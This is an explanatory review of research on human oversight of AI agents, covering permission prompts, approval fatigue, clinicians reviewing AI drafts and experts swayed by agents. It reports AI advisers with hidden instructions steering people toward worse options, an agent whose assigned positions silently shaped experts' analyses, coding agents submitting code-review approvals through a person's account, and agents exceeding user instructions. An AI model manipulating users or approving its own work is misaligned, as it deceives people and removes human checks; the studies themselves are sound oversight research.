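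Selection like this must explain part of the real curve. The study included only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The left end of the curve includes people who tried Claude Code for an afternoon, while the right end includes only the heaviest users. But selection can't explain the whole curve, because a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful, and Amazon saw the same kind of change among Kiro users.

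Experienced users also do different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. After controls for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% before the controls. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect who the experts are and what they work on.

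The February curves for auto-approval and interruptions have no such controls. They also cover months when the work was changing. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Personal differences are probably large as well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they reported giving their agents varied more between developers than between activities.

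The settings figures can't show how strongly the default affects users. If 25% of sessions start with prompts bypassed, the other 75% come from people who want prompts, people who have never looked at the settings, and people who have replaced most prompts with rules. Only the second group keeps the prompts because they are the default. To estimate the size of that group, researchers would need to know how many similar users turn prompts on when they are off by default.

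### What the August change could reveal

Anthropic made that comparison possible on August 14, 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The company could compare people who signed up shortly before and shortly after that date, much as Choi and colleagues compared employees hired before and after a change in their pension plan. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a difference in how many used prompts after, say, 50 sessions would mostly reflect the default.

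Comparing all users before and after the change would work less well, because the change didn't affect everyone. People who had never set a default moved to auto mode and got a notice. Those who had set a different default might be asked once about switching, and nothing changed for those with a pinned default. Enterprise customers stayed on the old arrangement for now. They could serve as a comparison group, though developers at a large company differ in many ways from people who pay for their own subscriptions.

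Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any of these comparisons. In its October update, it announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps but did not report how many Claude Code users stayed in auto mode or went back to prompts.

If 75% of sessions keep prompts when they are the default, the average odds ratio of 3.4 from research on defaults in general gives a rough estimate that 47% would have them if users had to switch them on (odds of 3 divided by 3.4 are about 0.88 to 1). The true share could be much lower, because the 75% overstates how many sessions relied on prompts and because users who switch prompts back on take on extra work. These users also have to reject an explicit recommendation, since Anthropic announced the change with a claim that auto mode is safer than a typical user answering prompts.

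### Assistants for email and other everyday tasks

Almost everything known about oversight settings comes from programmers. The closest thing to broader data is the part of Anthropic's February study that covers its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls and estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

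Even in this sample, about half of the activity is software engineering. The sample also measures something different from the Claude Code figures, because the company that builds a product decides whether it has an approval step. Its customers may never see a setting they could change. A high share of human involvement could therefore mean that users like to check, or that they can't turn the checks off.

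People may treat an inbox differently from a code project. Programmers can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it, which makes it safer to let the agent run and look at the result later. After an agent sends an email, it is too late to stop a mistake from reaching the recipient. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so people who do connect an assistant to their inbox may be less cautious than average. But an assistant that asks only before it sends or deletes something might interrupt them a few times a day instead of every few minutes, which would give them less reason to turn the prompts off.

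## Do people read confirmation prompts before approving?

Users who leave permission prompts on approve nearly all of them, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how many they read. Researchers faced the same problem with browser warnings and phone permission lists long before AI assistants.

### Browser and phone warnings

Most people heed most kinds of browser warning, contrary to popular opinion and much of the earlier research. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined usage data from Firefox and Chrome that covered more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They also clicked through a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure, and about 70% of Chrome's. For both kinds of warning, the click-through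 rate was at least twice as high in Chrome as in Firefox.

Far fewer users read Android's permission lists, which showed the permissions an app wanted before installation and let users cancel if the list looked excessive. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of 308 Android users with a laboratory experiment. In the survey, 17.5% said they looked at permissions. In the laboratory, 17% looked at them while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to a presentation by Egelman (2012).

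An assistant's permission prompt is somewhere between a browser warning and the Android list. It stops the user, as a browser warning does, but a browser warning appears only when the browser has found a specific problem, while most of the actions an assistant's prompt describes are harmless. The prompt also appears after the user has asked for the job, much as the Android list came with every app after the user had chosen it.

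People become less likely to read confirmation prompts as they get used to seeing them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and others that found less habituation when the appearance of the warnings changed.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, using visual cues to steer people toward the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of users who followed the warning's advice by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%. The threat was the same, so the wording and layout must have caused much of the increase.

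This doesn't prove that more people read the warning, because people who read nothing may also click a prominent "safe" button. Google could promote one answer because leaving a suspicious site is nearly always the safer choice. An assistant can't steer users toward "reject" when most of its confirmation prompts describe actions they want.

### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

Anthropic published the largest controlled test of permission prompts in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects.

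Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured. This matters because people who knew the study was about prompts would probably have read them more carefully.

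Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
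| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, sampling error leaves a range of about 11.5% to 15.7% for the human detection rate. The table also shows that if a command had to get past both the testers and auto mode, the detection rate would have been 943 out of 1,053 (89.6%), barely higher than with auto mode alone. Testers were no better at catching the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than the ones it blocked (15%).

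Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat.

Habituation probably explains part of the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them, so the late group could have been more careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

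Habituation explains only a small part of the failure, even if it caused the whole decline. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may already have had the habit from their own work, and others may not have recognized the danger or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. On these figures, limiting every session to a handful of prompts would still leave most dangerous commands uncaught.

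### Objections to the experiment

The testers may have known that a command that wiped the test environment would destroy none of their work. Developers say that context affects how closely they check requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer, which few people would approve on their own machine.

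The experiment lacked real stakes, so the detection rate on real projects may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be about six and a half times as high to match auto mode's rate on the same commands. The experiment could also have overestimated the rate, because the testers knew they were being watched and each met a dangerous command within one session, whereas a developer may go weeks without seeing one. On balance, the missing stakes probably affect the exact rate more than the conclusion that people catch fewer dangerous commands than auto mode does.

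Planting only one command per person also leaves the 13.6% ambiguous. It could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, the average is a poor guide to how a careful reader performs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment supports a claim about typical reviewers, but finding out how many reviewers differ from them would take several planted commands per person.

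The August article also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands and be useless, so the comparison with auto mode is incomplete without one. A rough comparison is possible for the testers, because Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers did the same with their ordinary prompts, they were about four and a half times as likely to reject a dangerous one:

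13.6% / 3% ≈ 4.5

So some of them were reading. After 50 prompts the ratio falls to 5% / 3%, or about 1.7, which is not far from rejecting at random. Anthropic had reported in March that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 by its own staff. That was an earlier version on different work, but the low rate makes it unlikely that auto mode reached 89% simply by blocking a lot.

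The choice of commands could change the conclusion, and Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous but doesn't list them. In ordinary use, many harmful actions are dangerous only because the user didn't want them, such as deleting old branches of a project when the user meant something else. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

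Users ought to have an advantage in spotting commands they never asked for, because they know what they agreed to. The experiment doesn't measure how often they would catch such a command when it looks ordinary. The testers were working on assigned tasks in someone else's environment, and the commands swapped in from outside had little to do with anyone's intentions. The experiment does show that people miss commands that would look bad to anyone who read them.

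Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and reports in the same article that teams on auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A company in that position might pick commands that its own reviewer handles well, which would inflate the 89%. It is harder to see how that interest would produce 910 approvals, because the vendor recorded the clicks and the commands were supposed to be easy to spot. Anthropic's interest is therefore more reason to doubt the size of the gap than to doubt that people catch few planted commands.

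Outside commentators have mostly accepted the human result. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about attacks on AI agents, wrote on his blog that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant requests to click OK won't produce safe behavior. He pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection (hidden instructions in content that an agent reads), but not of the 13.6%. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment.

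### What happens when people expect trouble

Two independent studies from the same month used different methods, and people did much better in both.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes data from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, players caught 66.3% of the threats on average. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer.

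Some of this success came from blocking too many safe commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but they both caught every threat and blocked at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8% of cases. At the other extreme, 7% approved every prompt.

The other study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), covers everyday tasks instead of programming. Americans who work outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one version of the study, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. Participants blocked 59.6% of the other seven, which went beyond those tasks.

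Participants were also selective. They rejected 60% of the actions they had reason to stop, but only 5.9% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, which is long enough to read a sentence or two.

Their approvals varied a lot from one action to another:

| Action beyond the user's request | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
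| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% |

Approving the call to the airport may be a reasonable choice rather than an oversight failure, since many people would welcome the call even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68% of the others. The remaining approvals are harder to excuse. For example, about a third of participants let the assistant permanently delete a file not mentioned in their instructions.

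| Study | Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested items | What reviewers knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | Not that prompts were the subject | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | That their task was to supervise the assistant | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Over 40,000 plays of a game | About 34% of commands | That some commands were threats | 66.3% |

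None of these detection rates transfers directly to daily use. In the game and the simulated day, participants should have rejected more than a third of the prompts, which teaches people to keep checking. Both ended before anyone could answer 50 prompts, and nobody's real files or money were at risk. The game probably attracted people who like security puzzles.

Players who expected threats recognized nearly nine in ten of the obviously destructive commands, so many people who work with code can tell that such a command is dangerous. If the paid testers had similar knowledge, most of their misses came from not looking or not caring, rather than from being unable to judge. This fits the browser studies, where people respond much better to a message that appears only when something is wrong than to one that comes with every app.

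### When reading the prompt is not enough

Even users who read a prompt sometimes can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

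A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks like a routine installation step, but the prompt doesn't show what is in the file. A user would have to read the code before they could give a meaningful answer.

Incident reports can't show how common either problem is, since people write them only after something goes wrong. They suggest the two problems make each other worse, because a user who can't learn anything from a prompt has little reason to read the next one.

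In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents check which file the request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or the title of the request. Someone with either habit would notice a deletion in the wrong folder but not a harmful script with an innocent name. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

People can also check actively and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose finished work sometimes contained a defect that produced no error message. They ran tests and inspected the output, but not in a way that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The study covered completed work, not permission prompts, where people usually have less time and less to look at.

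### Careful about code, less careful about actions

A developer can be thorough in one kind of review and casual in another. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how carefully they review agent-written code and how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. These actions include running destructive commands, reading secret files and connecting to the internet.

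Overall, 64% said they often approve at least one of these types without close review. The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully review most or all of the generated code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful code review therefore barely predicted whether someone also looks closely at actions.

The "at least one of seven" threshold is easy to meet. For each type, a minority of developers reported this habit, from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. Quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can also be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat their measure as one of habit, not error.

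Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of request without checking, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas with a shell command they have to predict the effects, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never show up in the code.

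Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Of the 147 who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none (an odds ratio of about 3). Developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

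Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. That alone could produce the pattern, so we can't conclude that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Wu and colleagues adjusted for recruitment method and for how often and how long each person had used agents, which lowered the odds ratio only slightly, to 2.76 (95% interval 1.32 to 5.78). But frequency and length of use don't capture other differences between users, such as how many prompts they answer in a day or how much trouble their own approvals have caused them.

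All of these answers are also self-reports from a single point in time. People may misremember their habits or describe better ones than they have. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously fast. They found the same general patterns in both recruitment channels. The safest conclusion is that awareness of the risks is not enough to make people check. Safety training that only tells developers about past incidents would face the same problem.

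### What a rise from 93% to 97% can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, its figure was 97%. The share of prompts rejected therefore fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, in under five months.

Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rise in approvals since March could mean that users became more careless or that Claude improved, and the two published rates fit either explanation. For example, users in March might have received seven unwanted requests per 100 prompts and rejected all seven. If a better model made only three unwanted requests per 100 in August, equally careful users would approve 97%. But if ten requests per 100 were unwanted in both months, users caught at most seven of them in March and at most three in August.

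The users and prompts being measured also changed. Users who created allow rules stopped seeing many routine requests they would have approved anyway. Others moved to auto mode, which had been an option since March, and they were probably among the least patient with prompts. Both changes should have raised the share of remaining prompts that users rejected. The share fell anyway, which suggests that something else had a fairly strong effect, perhaps better models, more fatigue or an influx of new users who trust the assistant.

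Or Anthropic may have counted differently. The August article separates requests for single actions, of which users reject 3%, from plans that Claude submits for approval, of which they reject 39%. The March article gives one figure for "permission prompts" and doesn't explain what it includes. If it included plans, and if users rejected each kind at the August rates, then plans would have to make up only about 11% of the March total to account for the whole difference:

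0.89 × 3% + 0.11 × 39% ≈ 7%

Neither article indicates that this happened, but a change of definition could easily look like a change in behavior. Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by grading a random sample of prompts from each month. If the share of unwanted requests fell by half, as rejections did, users were about as attentive in August as in March.

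## Do people correct what an assistant has drafted or recommended?

An editable draft works as a default because sending it unchanged takes the least effort. It is also harder to judge than a permission prompt, because it may be right except for one sentence, which the user has to find before they can correct it.

Clinicians' replies to patients are the best-studied case. Some hospitals have a language model draft replies to messages patients send through an online portal. The clinician can edit the draft, send it unchanged or ignore it. Clinicians should be likely to check these drafts, because they have years of training and are responsible for what they send.

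### Doctors and drafts with planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-generated replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers examined the doctors' edits to see whether they had removed each error before "sending" the reply.

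Twenty doctors each handled four flawed replies to patients, each with a different error. For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. As a result, 52 to 60 of the 80 replies would have reached a patient with the problem still there.

Biro and colleagues also found that seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without changing a word. Between 13 and 15 left the error in, so at least four doctors per draft, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the text and still missed the mistake. An edit is better evidence of attention than a click on "approve", but it doesn't show that the person checked the part that mattered, because a doctor may soften the greeting and cut a paragraph but leave the wrong advice in.

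With 20 doctors, these rates are imprecise. If 14 of 20 miss an error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The doctors also knew that no patient would receive the replies, and in a clinic they might remember the patient and notice that something is off. But more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, which gave an attentive reader repeated chances to become suspicious. It's hard to say whether these differences raised or lowered the rate of missed errors overall. Lack of expertise is not a good explanation for most of the misses, because these were doctors reading about medicine.

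### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In daily practice, clinicians leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. These professionals used the drafts 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after refinements to the model's instructions.

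This result is compatible with the simulation's because the two concern different steps. In the New York system, clinicians could start with the draft, begin a reply from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The draft therefore became the default only after a clinician chose it, and from then on every sentence stayed in the reply unless someone changed it.

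Ignoring a draft is also much easier than correcting one, because a clinician can dismiss a draft that is too long or sounds wrong without finding a specific error. Clinicians presumably use the drafts that look right, and errors in those drafts are the hardest to notice. A 19.4% usage rate limits how many flawed drafts can reach patients, but it doesn't measure how many errors clinicians catch in the drafts they use.

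Better drafts may reduce the number of flawed replies less than hoped, because people use them more. When use rises from 12% to 20%, the share of used drafts with errors has to fall by 40% to keep the number of flawed drafts used constant (12/20 = 0.6). The New York study doesn't report that share, so the refinements could have raised or lowered the number.

How much clinicians edit AI drafts is less clear. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. It found that in real-world pilots, adoption was low and clinicians almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them. But the drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so some of that editing is probably trimming. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into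 another. By this measure, deleting a friendly closing paragraph counts as far more editing than correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg.

An early trial suggests that clinicians spend time reading. Between June and August 2023, 52 primary care physicians got the drafting tool either immediately or after a delay, and another 70 worked without it, ZME Science reports. Physicians with the drafts spent 21.8% longer reading messages and saved no significant time on replying. To check a draft properly, a doctor has to read the patient's message, read the draft and compare the two, and may also need to open the medical record. Hospitals that buy the tool to save time therefore face a trade-off, because much of the available saving comes from skipping some of these steps.

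A draft's text gives readers few signs that it may be wrong. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and others in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They recognized the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' replies 50% of the time. They rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, an assistant professor who worked on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). The analysis found that drafts often missed clinical context.

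Someone who reads only the draft can't see this kind of omission. For example, a draft reply might recommend ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease. The sentence is fluent, friendly and correct for most people, so to catch the error the doctor has to remember the kidney disease or look it up.

### Suggestions that lean one way

A user who can spot factual errors in a draft may still not see anything to correct when the draft favors one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree.

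Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to suggest text favoring one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved toward it.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in 2024 with two preregistered experiments on other public issues, involving 2,582 participants in total. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning participants about the possible bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

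The failed warnings matter because a warning label is the easiest fix for a company to offer, and companies already put one under many chat windows. The result is consistent with the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, in which people who had heard about security incidents were no more cautious with approvals. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence to distrust, and a writer who accepts a suggested sentence has, to a small extent, made the argument themselves.

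The writers' new views may still be right, since a good argument can change people's minds. A September 2026 experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* removed that ambiguity by giving each decision a best answer. Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 participants rate four options in everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers were neutral. Others had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and some of those also used established influence tactics.

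The hidden instructions raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The largest shift was 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still found the advisers helpful:

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
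|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective plus influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Participants did give the steering advisers somewhat lower marks, so the manipulation wasn't completely invisible. But in the emotional decisions, ratings of the adviser with only a hidden objective were practically the same as for the neutral one. A company that relied on satisfaction scores to detect biased advice would miss it there. (The participants were consulting an adviser, not editing a text, so the sizes of the shifts don't carry over to drafts.)

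### Who reviews code that agents write

For programmers, the equivalent of a draft reply is an agent's pull request, a proposed change that someone can merge into the program or reject. Many teams require approval from someone other than the author. In principle, this requirement is a stronger safeguard than an editable draft, because the change is not merged if nobody acts.

An agent can supply the approval too. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 pull requests merged over twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis software startup where Manji is technical lead. About 84% of them involved agents. From October 3, GitHub, which hosts the code, required every change to the main version to pass an automated test and be approved by someone other than its author.

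All 263 changes that people or their agents merged after that date met the approval rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. If the days before enforcement became continuous are included, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all of those approvals.

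The 27% includes approvals that relayed a decision Manji had made, so it isn't the share of changes that nobody reviewed. The other approvals in that group left the decision to agents instructed to look for faults, and Manji kept no record of which were which. We also can't assume that a person read the other 73%, because one of the two engineers who gave approvals also relied on reviewing agents, though that engineer checked their findings and made the decision.

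Until late September, administrators at Bashi AI could merge changes without an approval, and most merges went through without one. After the team made review compulsory, every change got an approval, but agents submitted many of those approvals. The rule was much more reliable at producing recorded approvals than at getting people to look at the changes.

Bashi AI is a three-person engineering team whose lead was running many agents at once, so its percentages are weak evidence about the industry. But the conditions that produced them are becoming common. Manji notes that GitHub's AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count toward the required number of approvals. The volume of code also makes human review harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and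 20,000 after adopting agents. At 500 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines takes half of a 40-hour week. Even so, about half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they carefully review most or all of their agents' code, which is a separate habit from checking the agents' actions.

Some users can't review code. Ferris and Bonilla describe a healthcare practice where an operator with no formal training in software engineering directed coding agents to build the scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. She tried each new feature in a private copy of the system, had separate agents review the code, and decided herself what went live. The agents had no access to production data.

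This worked well for things she could see on a screen but poorly for things she could know only through a report from other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate from only the checks that produced a result, so missing checks didn't affect it. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

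In response, the operator stopped trusting a test "just because it passes". She had the agents recreate a known failure and confirmed that the test caught it. This is one case, and she helped build the system that the study evaluates, so it can't show that her approach led to fewer defects than code review would have. But it suggests that a person without expertise can contribute by comparing what the software does with what they know it is supposed to do.

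The two engineers at Bashi AI similarly told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. Noticing the missing clinical context in the doctors' drafts also required information that wasn't in the drafts. It is convenient to review only the draft, but reading it carefully is often not enough to catch its problems.

### An agent whose preferences came from a coin flip

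The studies above mix two questions: whether people accept what an assistant proposes and whether the proposal was good. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, separates them. It also covers decisions with no single right answer, which experts are supposed to settle with their own judgment. According to the paper, people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

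In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, analyze a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy. All had passed a test of their knowledge, and 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years of experience, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

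The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of the farms had enrolled. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and its threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. It hadn't defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions each analyst faced, all with two defensible options:

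| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

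For each decision and each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and a hidden instruction assigned it that position. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent's position had been assigned.

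A coin flip determined the agent's position in the trial, so the choices analysts would have made alone would match it half the time. On the first four decisions, the analysts' choices matched it 86% of the time.

One way to read that number is to imagine that the agent settles some share s of the decisions outright and has no effect on the rest, half of which match by luck:

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72

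This agrees with the effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. They had registered four such effects in advance of the analysis:

| What they measured | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
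| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The last row shows that analysts who had already formed a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. This is the closest the trial comes to showing people give up their own judgment, but it probably rests on few cases. The agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of the 200 decisions, which leaves about 46 in which the analyst went first.

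In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and an option the agent had favored became part of the analysis. This resembles a default more than persuasion. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

### Why the final recommendation moved less

The effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −1 to 35 points. With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is weak evidence that the agent had no influence.

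The 17 points measure only what happened when the agent argued for or against expanding the service, not its total influence on what the board would hear. By then, the analyst had an estimate of the productivity gain that depended on the first four decisions. Each of those decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points, 新智元 reports, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. An analyst who honestly followed the estimate would therefore often reach a recommendation that four earlier coin flips had made likely.

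In a further, exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted the analysts' recommendations using only the agent's assigned positions on those four decisions. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The analysis included only analysts who recommended expanding or ending the service, not those who recommended a one-year trial. With fewer than 50 cases, some of that accuracy may be luck. Someone who checks only the final recommendation is checking the decision that the agent directly influenced least.

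### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterward, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's position. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

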